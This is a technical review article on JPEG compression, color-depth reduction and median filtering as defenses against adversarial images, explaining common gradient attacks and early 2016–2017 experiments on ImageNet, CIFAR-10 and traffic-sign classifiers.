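# JPEG compression, color-depth reduction and median smoothing as defenses against adversarial images

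## Adversarial perturbations, and what JPEG, color-depth reduction and median filtering do to an image

JPEG compression, color-depth reduction and median smoothing are common image-processing operations that researchers have proposed since 2016 as defenses against adversarial images. An adversarial image is a picture to which an attacker has made very slight, computed changes so that an image classifier mislabels it while a person notices little or nothing. The defense simplifies each incoming picture before classification, in the hope of removing those changes while keeping the subject recognizable. It takes little computation and requires no change to the classifier. Early tests gave good results, largely because they used attacks that weren't designed to handle the simplification, and later attacks that were designed for it defeated the defense.

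### Perturbations and their size

A common input for an image classifier is a grid of 224 × 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, which makes 150,528 numbers. A neural network turns these numbers into a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. Most experiments on these defenses use ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Some use CIFAR-10, with 32 × 32 color pictures in ten classes, or MNIST, with grayscale handwritten digits.

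An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixel values, computed to make a classifier mislabel it. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) states the attacker's problem in a form that fits nearly all of this literature. Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, f(x) is the label the classifier gives x, Δ(x, x′) is the distance between the two images, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest distance the attacker may use. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so it needs f(x′) ≠ f(x) and Δ(x, x′) ≤ ε. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label t, so it needs f(x′) = t within the same budget. On ImageNet a targeted attack is much harder, because only one of the 999 wrong labels counts as success.

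The real standard for "small" is human perception, which nobody can compute reliably. Researchers use a norm of the difference x′ − x in its place, and three norms are common:

- L∞ is the largest change to any single value. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 8 gray levels may change every value in the image, but none by more than 8.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length: square all the changes, add them up, take the root.
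- L0 is the number of pixels that differ at all, whatever the size of the difference.

A perturbation budget in one norm has no exact equivalent in another. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, moving all 150,528 values in an image by one gray level, 1/255, produces a change with an L2 length of √150,528 / 255, or 1.52. *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images* (Shin and Song) reports an average of 1.51 for a one-step attack with exactly this L∞ budget, presumably because values already at the end of the scale cannot move further. An L2 budget of 1.52 would also allow an attacker to turn two values from fully dark to fully bright and leave the rest unchanged. A filter that removes those two specks may do little about an invisible one-level change spread across the whole image.

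Some of the experiments use a variant of L2. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, divide the L2 length of the perturbation by that of the image and average over all images. A value of 0.06 means that the perturbation's L2 length is, on average, 6% of the image's.

### The attacks

Nearly every attack here relies on the gradient of the loss, which is the number a network is trained to reduce. The loss J(x, y) is high when the network's output for image x doesn't match the correct label y. In training, backpropagation computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and the same procedure can compute its slope with respect to each pixel value. An attacker who has the network can therefore compute, for all 150,528 values at once, whether raising or lowering each value increases the loss.

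The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, uses this information in a single step. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Every value moves by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its slope. The formula is based on the idea that networks behave almost linearly over short distances. If the loss were exactly linear, with slope wᵢ for the i-th value, the FGSM step would raise it by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|), the largest increase possible within the same L∞ limit. With 150,528 terms in the sum, individually negligible slopes add up to a large effect. In one test by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead subtracts ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, t)) to lower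 the loss for the target label t (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, a 2019 survey).

Iterated FGSM, also called I-FGSM or the basic iterative method (BIM), repeats the step and recomputes the gradient each time, which corrects for the curvature that a single step ignores. Its definition varies between papers. Xu and colleagues take steps of a small size α and clip the result to stay within ε of the original. Shin and Song take N = 10 steps of ε/N each. Guo and colleagues take a full step of ε every time, so ten steps can change a pixel value by up to 10ε, and they report the attack's strength by its relative L2 length instead. ε therefore does not always denote the same budget in different papers. Later work mostly uses projected gradient descent (PGD), a version that starts from a random point within the budget.

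DeepFool looks for the shortest L2 step that changes the label, rather than working within a fixed budget. With two classes and a linear score h(x) whose sign decides the label, the shortest path to the boundary runs along the gradient and has length |h(x)| / ‖∇h(x)‖. If the score is 3 and the gradient has length 2, the boundary is 1.5 away. Real networks are not linear, so DeepFool takes this step, linearizes again at the new point and repeats until the label changes.

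Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack, usually abbreviated CW, also minimizes the perturbation but does so by general-purpose optimization. In the untargeted L2 form that Guo and colleagues use, the attacker minimizes

‖x − x′‖² + λ · max(−κ, Z(x′)_orig − max of Z(x′)_k over all other classes k)

Here Z(x′)_k is the network's score for class k before conversion to a probability, and "orig" is the original label. The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second falls as another class's score rises relative to the original's, and stops falling once that class leads by κ. With κ = 0, increasing the lead doesn't reduce the second term, so the result tends to lie just across the boundary. A larger κ produces a more confident mistake but requires a larger perturbation. Carlini and Wagner also made L∞ and L0 versions. The L0 version runs the L2 attack repeatedly, freezing the pixels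 that matter least after each run, until the attack fails.

Xu and colleagues ran these attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs against an undefended MobileNet, a small network meant for phones. Their figures show roughly what each kind of perturbation looks like. In the table, the CW rows are attacks targeting the next class in the list, and the other rows are untargeted attacks.

| Attack | Success | Largest change, in gray levels | L2 (values from 0 to 1) | Pixels changed | Seconds per image |
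|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99% | 2 | 3.01 | 99% | 0.02 |
| Iterated FGSM | 100% | 1 | 1.41 | 98% | 0.2 |
| DeepFool | 89% | 7 | 0.73 | 98% | 60 |
| CW, L2 | 90% | 5 | 0.67 | 32% | 21 |
| CW, L∞ | 99% | 1.5 | 1.31 | 85% | 211 |
| CW, L0 | 100% | 229 | 6.83 | 0.3% | 608 |

DeepFool and CW-L2 perturbations are less than a quarter as long as those of FGSM. An image that has barely crossed a decision boundary can easily fall back over it when anything disturbs the pixels, even something not designed as a defense. A test in which compression defeats a minimal perturbation is therefore weaker evidence for the defense than it seems, because the attacker could have used a slightly larger perturbation to move the image further from the boundary.

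### What the attacker knows

If T is the simplifying operation, the defended system computes f(T(x)) instead of f(x). A static attacker computes the perturbation against f alone. An adaptive attacker knows about T and designs the perturbation against T and f together. Even with the same access to the network and the same budget, the two attackers can get very different results.

The terms "white-box" and "gray-box" do not reliably separate static attackers, who are unaware of the defense, from adaptive ones, who know about it. Xu and colleagues assume an adversary who has full access to the trained model but is unaware of the squeezing step, and they speak of "white-box attack techniques." Guo and colleagues use "gray-box" for the same situation, in which the attacker knows the network's architecture and parameters but not the defense. Many other authors reserve "white-box" for an attacker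 who knows everything, including the defense. A reader who compares "white-box" results from two papers may therefore be comparing a static attacker with an adaptive one. Using "static" and "adaptive" instead avoids this confusion.

Clean accuracy is the percentage of unperturbed images that a system labels correctly. Simplifying the images is likely to lower it, because some of the discarded detail was useful. Robust accuracy is the percentage that the system still labels correctly under a particular attack with a particular budget, so the figure cannot be interpreted unless both are stated.

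### JPEG, step by step

JPEG compression, which dates from 1992, can serve as a defense if the system compresses each incoming image, immediately decompresses it and passes the result to the classifier. Shin and Song describe the hope that, because JPEG preferentially keeps what the human visual system needs, it might also keep what matters for classification and discard the perturbation, which people can hardly see.

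**Color conversion.** The encoder first converts red, green and blue (R, G and B) into one brightness channel, Y, and two color channels, Cb and Cr. The JPEG standard leaves the choice of color space to the application, and the customary conversion comes from a companion specification, *JPEG File Interchange Format, Version 1.02*. Y is a weighted average of the three colors, with weights of 0.299 for red, 0.587 for green and 0.114 for blue. Cb and Cr measure how far blue and red differ from Y, with Cb = 128 + 0.564(B − Y) and Cr = 128 + 0.713(R − Y).

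A perturbation that adds 8 to all three colors of a pixel raises Y by 8 and does not change Cb or Cr. One that adds 8 to red and subtracts 8 from green mostly changes Cr, which rises by 7.3, while Y falls by 2.3.

**Chroma subsampling.** People see fine detail in brightness much better than in color, so the encoder usually averages Cb and Cr over squares of 2 × 2 pixels and stores one value of each per square. This halves the number of values in a 224 × 224 image, from 150,528 to 75,264. The averaging removes a color perturbation whose sign alternates from pixel to pixel but doesn't change one that is constant across each square.

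**Blocks and the cosine transform.** The encoder cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 values, subtracts 128 from every value, and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which ITU's *Information Technology* (1992), the text of the standard, defines as

S(v,u) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σₓ Σᵧ s(y,x) · cos[(2x+1)uπ/16] · cos[(2y+1)vπ/16]

where s(y,x) is the value in row y and column x, all indices run from 0 to 7, and C is 1/√2 for index 0 and 1 for every other index. The 64 results are the DCT coefficients. Each measures the strength of one wave pattern in the block, from S(0,0), which is eight times the block's average, to S(7,7), which is close to a checkerboard. With this normalization the transform is a pure rotation of 64-dimensional space. A perturbation has the same L2 length before and after it, and the inverse transform recovers the block exactly.

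**Quantization.** The encoder then divides each coefficient S by an entry Q of a quantization table and rounds to the nearest whole number, k = round(S/Q). The standard prescribes no table, but its annex *Examples and guidelines* (ISO/IEC, 1993) gives one for brightness and one for color, both derived from experiments on what viewers can see. Each has 64 entries in an 8 × 8 grid, with the lowest frequencies at the top left. Along the top row of the brightness table, where only the horizontal frequency increases, the entries are 16, 11, 10, 16, 24, 40, 51 and 61. Down the diagonal, where the horizontal and vertical frequencies increase together, they are 16, 12, 16, 29, 68, 104, 120 and 99.

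Each number is a quantization step, the spacing between the values that the coefficient can take after compression and decompression. The slowest waves have fairly fine steps of 10 to 16, and the fastest have steps of around 100. The color table is coarser, with a step of 99 in most positions.

**Decoding.** The encoder's last stage is lossless packing, which doesn't affect the defense. The decoder unpacks the data and undoes the earlier operations in reverse order. It multiplies each whole number by its step, applies the inverse DCT, adds 128, clips the results to the range 0 to 255, enlarges the color channels and converts back to red, green and blue.

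Only subsampling and the quantizer's rounding lose information by design. The other steps are reversible apart from small numerical errors. Apart from subsampling, JPEG's effect on a perturbation therefore depends on how the perturbation's coefficients compare with the quantizer's step sizes. A uniform gray block, quantized with the unscaled brightness table, shows how uneven this effect is. Every pixel in the block has the value 128, so its coefficients are all zero.

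Adding 2 gray levels to every pixel raises the coefficient S(0,0) to 8 × 2 = 16, which is exactly one quantization step. The decoder then returns a block in which every pixel is 130, so this small, smooth perturbation survives in full.

The next perturbation alternately adds and subtracts 7 in a checkerboard, so it is three and a half times as large as the previous one. Most of its energy is in the coefficient S(7,7), which is 46. That is less than half the quantization step of 99, so it rounds to zero. All the smaller coefficients also round to zero, and the decoder returns a flat gray block with the perturbation completely removed.

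With a checkerboard of ±8, however, S(7,7) is 52.5, just over half the step size of 99, so it rounds up to one full step and decodes as 99. The decoded pattern peaks at about 24 gray levels near the middle of the block. Compression has strengthened the perturbation, increasing its L2 length from 64 to 99. In a real photograph, a coefficient may already be near a rounding boundary, so even a very small perturbation may change the value it rounds to.

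### The quality factor

Users normally set a quality factor q, and the encoder scales the quantization tables to match. The scaling rule comes from the Independent JPEG Group's software, libjpeg, and is not part of the JPEG standard. In Debian's *jcparam.c*, the scale is 50/q for q below 50 and 2 − 2q/100 from 50 up, so the tables apply as printed at q = 50. The software rounds each scaled entry to a whole number, with a minimum of 1 and, in ordinary use, a maximum of 255. The appendix of Shin and Song gives the same rule but has two apparent misprints. The brightness table has 10 where the standard has 101, and the DCT constants have a 0 in place of a 1, which would erase nearly every coefficient. The standard is the safer source for both when rebuilding the pipeline.

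| Quality factor | Scale | Step for S(0,0) | Step for the slowest horizontal wave | Step for S(7,7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90 | 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 20 |
| 75 | 0.5 | 8 | 6 | 50 |
| 50 | 1 | 16 | 11 | 99 |
| 25 | 2 | 32 | 22 | 198 |
| 10 | 5 | 80 | 55 | 255 |

Quality 75, the default in libjpeg, halves the quantization steps in the table. According to the annex, images compressed this way are usually nearly indistinguishable from the source. At this setting, the checkerboard on gray already survives at ±4. Settings that preserve the picture therefore also preserve much of the perturbation, while those that remove more of it, at quality 25 or 10, visibly damage the photograph. The first experiments with JPEG as a defense largely concerned this tradeoff.

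JPEG's quantization table is based on the thresholds of human vision, but a classifier may not depend on the same frequencies that people do. An attacker can also stay within an L∞ or L2 budget without using high frequencies.

### Color-depth reduction

Reducing the color depth applies rounding directly to the pixel values. Digital images normally use 8 bits for each color of each pixel, which allows 256 levels. To reduce that to i bits, Xu and colleagues put the value v on a scale from 0 to 1 and compute

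v′ = round(v · (2ⁱ − 1)) / (2ⁱ − 1)

The output stays on the same scale as the input, so the classifier needs no change. Xu and colleagues call this kind of operation a squeezer because it maps many similar images to one, and they use it mainly to detect attacks. Their system rejects an image if the classifier's probabilities for the original and squeezed versions differ by more than a set threshold. They chose 4 or 5 bits for color photographs after finding that people can hardly tell 4-bit images from the originals. Guo and colleagues used 3 bits.

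Reducing color depth to 3 bits leaves eight levels, spaced 255/7 or about 36.4 gray levels apart: 0, 36, 73, 109, 146, 182, 219 and 255. A pixel with the value 100 is 0.392 on the unit scale. Multiplying by 7 gives 2.75, which rounds to 3, and 3/7 of 255 is 109. If an attacker adds 8 to this pixel, the new value of 108 also goes to 109, so the change disappears. A pixel at 124 goes to 109 as well, but if the attacker adds 8, the new value of 132 goes to 146, so the change grows from 8 to about 36.

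The boundaries are 36.4 apart, so if pixel values are evenly spread, a change of 8 crosses one in 8/36.4 of all cases, or about 22%. The other pixels lose their perturbation entirely. But the pixels that cross a boundary change by 36.4, so the average change is still 8 per pixel, the same as before rounding. Rounding has concentrated the perturbation in fewer pixels without reducing its average size, and has more than doubled its L2 length. Each surviving change is still in the direction the attacker chose. If the classifier were linear, an attack spread over many thousands of pixels would on average lose none of its effect.

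Real classifiers are not linear, and pixel values are not always evenly spread. MNIST is the extreme case because its digits consist almost entirely of near-black and near-white pixels. Reduction to 1 bit puts the only boundary in the middle of the scale, so a black pixel has to rise by about 128 gray levels before the output changes, and a perturbation of 70 levels is removed completely. Color photographs have values everywhere on the scale and lack this margin. The same distinction applies to JPEG. The high-frequency coefficients of a smooth block cluster around zero, well inside one quantization step, whereas the low-frequency coefficients spread over many steps and let perturbations through on average.

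### Median filtering

A median filter replaces each pixel by the median of the values in a small window around it. Suppose a 3 × 3 window on a gray surface holds these nine values, in order of size:

98, 99, 100, 100, **101**, 102, 102, 103, 104

The fifth value, 101, is the output. If an attacker turns the pixel at 99 pure white, the sorted list becomes 98, 100, 100, 101, **102**, 102, 103, 104, 255, and the output rises by one gray level. A mean filter's output would rise by a ninth of the change, about 17 levels. Changing the pixel to 110 instead of white would also give a median of 102. With two, three or four white pixels, the fifth value still comes from an unaltered pixel, but with five the output is 255. An attacker must alter at least five of the nine pixels to push the output outside the range of the unaltered ones, and by altering five can set it to any value.

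This is why median filters are good at removing scattered black and white specks, and why Xu and colleagues found theirs particularly effective against L0 attacks, which change a few pixels by a lot. The filter also preserves most straight edges. When a 3×3 window is centered on a pixel beside a vertical edge, six of its nine pixels are on the same side of the edge as that pixel, so the median comes from that side. A line one pixel wide fills only three of the nine, so the filter removes it.

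Xu and colleagues used a 2 × 2 window as well as the 3 × 3 one. Four values have no single middle value, so their implementation takes the larger of the two middle values. Two brightened pixels are therefore enough to determine the output, but it takes three darkened ones.

The median filter does much less against a perturbation that changes every pixel. If all nine values in a window rise by 8, the median rises by 8. Mixed signs, as in an FGSM perturbation, don't remove the problem. In a flat region of value v, each window then holds only v + 8 and v − 8, and the filter outputs whichever is in the majority. The pattern becomes blotchier but keeps the same amplitude. Whether it still fools the classifier depends on how much of the attack's effect came from the fine detail.

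### Why rounding stops a gradient attack

JPEG and color-depth reduction both include a rounding step. The graph of a rounding function is a staircase, so its derivative is zero on each flat step and undefined at the jumps between steps. This property has little to do with how much of a perturbation the two methods remove. In the 3-bit example, pixels at 124 and 124.01 both become 109, so the derivative at 124 is zero, even though raising the pixel by 8 would raise the output by 36.

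By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to a pixel is the product of the slopes of all the operations between the pixel and the loss, so a single zero slope makes the whole product zero. An attacker who runs FGSM through the complete defended system f(T(x)) therefore gets a gradient of zeros almost everywhere. Because the sign of zero is zero, FGSM then leaves the image unchanged. Iterating does not help, because the second step starts from the same image as the first.

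A system with a zero gradient can still be sensitive to its input, but the gradient doesn't show which way to push the values. The output changes once a perturbation pushes enough of them over their boundaries, and the static attacks that get through do this by luck.

An attacker can compute gradients through a median filter directly. The filter's output always equals one of the pixels in the window, so its slope is 1 with respect to that pixel and 0 with respect to the others. In JPEG, the color conversion, the averaging, the DCT and their inverses are all linear apart from fixed offsets, so gradients pass through them too. The quantizer's rounding is the only operation an adaptive attacker has to replace, for instance with a smooth curve that closely follows the steps of the rounding function, as Shin and Song did.

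## The first JPEG experiments, 2016 to mid-2017

The first measurements of JPEG's effect on adversarial images came from research on attacks. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tested whether adversarial images still fool a classifier when its input comes from a camera. They printed clean and adversarial pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, cropped the photographs back to the original squares and passed them to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. Their attacks were static, meaning that they used the network's gradients but made no allowance for the printer or the camera.

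### How many adversarial images survive a transformation

Kurakin and colleagues measured the "destruction rate," the percentage of adversarial images that the network labels correctly again after the transformation, counting only images that it labels correctly when clean and incorrectly once perturbed. They tried FGSM, the basic iterative method, and the iterative least-likely class method, a targeted variant that steps repeatedly toward the class with the lowest predicted probability for the image. The table shows the destruction rates for printing and photographing, with ε in gray levels.

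| ε | FGSM | Basic iterative | Iterative least-likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% |
| 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |

Each figure comes from at most 102 randomly chosen images, so differences of a few points mean little, but the larger trends are clear enough. Large perturbations survived more often than small ones, and perturbations from the one-step attack survived more often than those from the iterated attacks. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterated attacks find subtler perturbations, which depend on exact pixel values and are therefore easier to destroy.

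They also repeated the test with images that the network misclassified with at least 80% confidence. The destruction rate fell from 12.5% to 5.1% with FGSM at ε = 16, but rose from 40.4% to 60.0% with the basic iterative method. Only the FGSM result fits the expectation that high-confidence images would lie further past the decision boundary and so survive better.

Kurakin and colleagues next tested simpler, purely digital transformations, including JPEG compression, to help explain their results with photographs. They perturbed 1,000 images from the ImageNet validation set with ε = 16 and compressed them at quality factors from 10 to 100. They also tested Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise, and changes of brightness and contrast. Changing brightness or contrast undid less than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative images and less than 20% of the least-likely class images. Blur, noise and JPEG had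 destruction rates of up to 80% or 90% for the iterated attacks. The paper gives that figure for the three transformations together and shows the rates at individual JPEG qualities only as curves. FGSM images were again the most robust, and no transformation at any setting undid all of the adversarial images.

Kurakin and colleagues did not propose JPEG as a defense. They expected attackers to improve on these results by modeling the transformation while computing the perturbation, as adaptive attackers do.

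### OverFeat at quality 75

In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) tested FGSM perturbations with ε = 1, 5 and 10 at a fixed JPEG quality factor of 75. Kurakin and colleagues had varied the quality factor and kept the perturbation at 16 gray levels.

Their classifier was OverFeat, a 2013 network with five convolutional and three fully connected layers, pretrained on ImageNet. For each image in the ImageNet validation set, they scaled the shorter side to 256 pixels, cropped the central 221 × 221 square, added an FGSM perturbation, and compressed the perturbed image. They then ran OverFeat on the original, adversarial and compressed versions, recording accuracy and the "top-label probability," the probability the network gave to the label it had ranked highest for the original image.

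In one example, OverFeat correctly labels a clean photograph of a lizard "agama" with a probability of 0.99. An adversarial perturbation with ε = 1 changes the label to "rock crab," with a probability of 0.93, and lowers the probability of "agama" to 0.00006. JPEG compression brings the probability of "agama" back up to 0.96.

The recovery was less complete over the whole validation set. The last column below is the share of the lost accuracy that compression restored, calculated from the other figures.

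| Image | Accuracy | Accuracy after JPEG | Mean top-label probability | The same after JPEG | Lost accuracy restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.58 | not tabulated | 0.61 | not tabulated | |
| FGSM, ε = 1 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 71% |
| FGSM, ε = 5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 32% |
| FGSM, ε = 10 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 16% |

JPEG restored most of the accuracy lost to perturbations of one gray level, but very little at ten. The missing entries in the first row matter because a defense that compresses every input also compresses clean images. The paper's plots show that compression somewhat lowers the average top-label probability of clean images and affects confidently classified ones least. Some of the gap between 0.48 and 0.58 is therefore probably due to compression itself, and the rest to perturbations it did not remove.

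FGSM normally raises the loss for the correct label, but Dziugaite and colleagues raised it for the label OverFeat predicted. OverFeat mislabels 42% of the clean images. For those images, the attack pushes the prediction away from a wrong label and may occasionally produce the right one. The accuracies under attack may therefore slightly understate the damage to images that OverFeat originally classified correctly.

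### The "JPG subspace"

Dziugaite and colleagues started from the geometrical idea that natural photographs make up a tiny part of all possible pixel grids. A network learns to classify on that part, which they call the data subspace, and training puts almost no constraint on its behavior elsewhere. An attacker can exploit this by moving an image slightly off the data subspace, into a region where the network's classifications are arbitrary but still confident.

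Projecting the image back onto the data subspace might remove the perturbation, but nobody knows how to describe that subspace well enough to do this. ImageNet consists of JPEG files, however, so its data subspace lies within the set of all JPEG images, which Dziugaite and colleagues call the "JPG subspace." JPEG compression moves any image into this larger set. It would remove a perturbation roughly at right angles to the JPG subspace but leave one that ran along it.

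They also considered a simpler explanation, that adversarial perturbations are so delicate that nearly any image processing destroys them. Their results at ε = 5 and 10 count against this, as do those of Kurakin and colleagues. The right-angle idea fits the result at ε = 1, but they noted that larger perturbations survive. They suggested examining the cosine transform of adversarial images to settle the question.

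The word "subspace" only loosely describes what JPEG does. Projection onto a true subspace removes every perturbation perpendicular to it, however large. JPEG rounds each coefficient to the nearest multiple of its quantization step, so its possible outputs form a grid of separate points, and a large enough perturbation in almost any brightness pattern moves the image to another grid point. Chroma subsampling is closer to a true projection because averaging cancels a color change that alternates within a 2 × 2 square, whatever its strength. OverFeat's training images had been JPEG files, but they were scaled and cropped after decompression, so the network never saw images that lay exactly on the grid. The clean test images did not lie on it either.

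Dziugaite and colleagues tested whether the particular changes made by JPEG mattered or whether any disturbance of similar size would work as well. They took the difference between each adversarial image before and after compression, shuffled its values randomly across the pixels, and added this "JPG noise" to the adversarial image. With ε = 1, accuracy was 0.07 with the shuffled noise, compared with 0.23 for the untreated adversarial images and 0.48 after real compression.

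So JPEG does more than randomly push an image back over the decision boundary. However, the shuffled noise used in the control may simply do more harm to the classifier. Compression makes most of its changes in fine detail, because its quantization steps are coarsest there, whereas shuffling spreads the same changes over all frequencies and into smooth areas such as sky. Adding the shuffled noise to clean images as well would have shown how much harm it does, but the published figures include no such test.

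### Comparing the perturbation with the quantization steps

Dziugaite and colleagues wrote that they didn't yet understand why JPEG reverses small perturbations. A short calculation, not in their paper, explains much of why the effect depends on the perturbation's size.

The cosine transform is linear, so the coefficients of a perturbed block are the coefficients of the clean block plus those of the perturbation, and one can analyze the perturbation separately. *Feature Distillation* (2018), a later proposal for a modified JPEG defense, gives this sum as an equation. Suppose the perturbation changes the brightness of all 64 pixels in a block by +ε or −ε. Its L2 length is √(64ε²) = 8ε. The transform preserves length, so the squares of the 64 coefficients also add up to 64ε², and their root mean square is ε. A single coefficient can reach 8ε at most, and only if the whole perturbation has the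 shape of that coefficient's wave.

These numbers have to be compared with the quantization steps. At quality 75, libjpeg's *jcparam.c* halves the standard brightness table, giving steps from 5 to 61. A coefficient that was zero in the clean block returns to zero if the perturbation moves it by less than half a step, so the thresholds range from 2.5 to 30.5.

| ε | Typical coefficient of the perturbation | Positions, out of 64, where this exceeds half a step |
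|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 13 |
| 10 | 10 | 23 |

At ε = 1, the typical coefficient of the perturbation is below every threshold, and rounding removes nearly all of the perturbation in a smooth block. At ε = 5, the typical coefficient exceeds the threshold at 13 positions, all of them low frequencies, and at ε = 10 it does so at 23 positions. This matches the OverFeat experiment, where recovery fell as ε increased.

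The calculation slightly overstates the perturbation, because FGSM changes red, green and blue separately, and brightness changes by the full ε only if all three changes have the same sign. If the signs are independent, the root-mean-square change in brightness is about 0.67ε, and fewer coefficients survive quantization.

A more serious limitation is the assumption that the clean coefficients are zero. This is roughly true of high frequencies in smooth areas but false of low frequencies, whose coefficients vary widely. Rounding these coefficients, like reducing color depth, preserves the perturbation on average, and even a tiny change can alter the rounded value when a coefficient is close to a rounding boundary.

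JPEG at quality 75 thus removes small perturbations from fine detail in smooth areas but has much less effect on broad, slow changes of brightness. *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) describes the same limitation. It attributes JPEG's successes to the quantization of high frequencies and reports that perturbations at lower frequencies remain. It also reports that quantization coarse enough to remove those perturbations damages the image so much that the classifier has trouble recovering the original label. How much JPEG limits an attacker depends on which frequencies the attack needs, and later experiments showed that low frequencies often suffice.

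### The authors' verdict, and a later test

Dziugaite and colleagues concluded that JPEG compression is "far from a solution" and could not by itself guard against the security risk, because even their largest perturbations are barely visible to an untrained eye. They had tested it against FGSM, the simplest attack available, with an attacker who made no allowance for compression.

JPEG does worse against stronger static attacks. In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) used JPEG at quality 75 as one of the baselines for their own defense. They attacked a ResNet-v2 on ImageNet with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, at an L∞ budget of 4 gray levels. The attack had full access to the network but ignored the compression, and robust accuracy was 14.29%. This figure shouldn't be read as typical, because the setup seems to have been unusually sensitive to JPEG. At quality 50,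 clean accuracy was only 44.97%, compared with 84.66% using *DRIFT*'s own filters. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the hope, which the results of Kurakin and colleagues might have encouraged, that iterated attacks are generally too fragile to survive compression.

### "Vaccination" and an ensemble of 81 votes

Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Intel were more optimistic in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (May 2017). They explicitly proposed JPEG as a defense and tried to improve it by varying the quality factor and retraining the classifier. They trained a small convolutional network on each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 43 kinds of sign, scaling the sign images to 48 × 48 pixels. Clean accuracy was 82.88% on CIFAR-10 and 97.83% on GTSRB. They attacked the networks with FGSM and DeepFool. In the paper's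 motivating example, the network classified a stop sign as a speed limit of 100, and JPEG compression restored the correct classification.

As Das and colleagues lowered the JPEG quality factor, attacks succeeded less often at first. At still lower quality the success rate rose again, probably because JPEG's own artifacts began to make the network misclassify images. The damage was greater on CIFAR-10 than on the traffic signs, which they attributed to CIFAR-10's small images. JPEG divides the brightness channel of a 32 × 32 image into only 16 blocks, compared with 784 for a 224 × 224 photograph, so a single object may occupy just a few of them.

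The biggest drop in DeepFool's success on CIFAR-10 came at quality 100, the mildest setting, where all quantization steps are 1 and rounding moves no coefficient by more than a half. Das and colleagues pointed out that JPEG averages the color channels at every quality factor, and guessed that DeepFool changes color much more than brightness. libjpeg does subsample color by default at every quality. The guess is plausible, but they report no run at quality 100 with subsampling switched off, which would have tested it.

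Another reason to expect the drop is that DeepFool's minimal perturbations leave the image just across the decision boundary, so a small change can easily move it back. Saving a picture as a JPEG also rounds computed pixel values to whole gray levels, and that rounding alone may be enough to undo a perturbation this small. Either way, the drop has more to do with how small DeepFool's perturbations are than with JPEG compression.

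Das and colleagues then dealt with the artifacts by retraining on compressed ordinary images. They called this "vaccination," although the training used no adversarial images. For each dataset they trained nine networks, one at each quality from 100 down to 20 in steps of 10. The first started from the original network's weights and each later one from the weights of the one before, which made the training quick. The vaccinated networks generally did better than the original on compressed clean images, especially at low quality. The network trained at quality 20 was best on images of quality 20 and worst on images of quality 100, and the one trained at 100 showed the reverse. Perturbations computed against the original network also fooled the vaccinated ones, but the more heavily a network's training images had been compressed, the less often this happened.

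An attacker who obtained the original network might recreate a vaccinated network and attack that. To guard against this, Das and colleagues combined all nine vaccinated networks. Their system compresses each image at nine quality factors, runs every version through every network, and takes the most common of the 81 answers. The table gives accuracies for attacks on the original network.

| Images | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, ensemble | Traffic signs, original | Traffic signs, ensemble |
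|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.88% | 83.19% | 97.83% | 98.59% |
| FGSM | 28.97% | 79.57% | 41.00% | 73.37% |
| DeepFool | 27.44% | 82.71% | 68.19% | 91.70% |

The FGSM budget was 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.08 on the signs, or about 5 and 20 gray levels if pixel values ran from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10 the ensemble restored almost all of the lost accuracy, far more than JPEG had restored for OverFeat at a similar budget. Accuracy on clean images also rose slightly.

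It isn't clear how much of this is due to JPEG. The paper compares one network with nine, and a vote among several networks often beats a single one even without compression. The attack was also computed for the original network's weights, and a perturbation usually loses some of its effect on networks with different weights, such as the nine that voted. The paper doesn't include an ensemble of nine networks trained and tested on uncompressed images, which would have separated these effects from that of JPEG. DeepFool also seems to have run at less than full strength, since it is supposed to continue until the label changes but left the undefended sign classifier with an accuracy of 68%.

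Das and colleagues described their analysis as preliminary, but claimed that the ensemble could protect a model from multiple types of attack without knowledge of the model. In a December 2017 blog post, *Defending AI with JPEG Compression*, Das still presented JPEG as a "model agnostic defense." The ensemble's successor, *Shield* (2018), added random variation in the quality factor from block to block.

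In the 2017 experiments, Das and colleagues attacked the original network and each vaccinated network separately, but not all of them together. They found that attacking one vaccinated network did not greatly affect most of the others, and inferred that whichever network an adversary chose, the rest would make up for it. But an adversary with access to all nine networks could add up their losses and follow the gradient of the sum, which would give a perturbation that works against many of them at once. The networks may well have had weaknesses in common, since each had started from its predecessor's weights.

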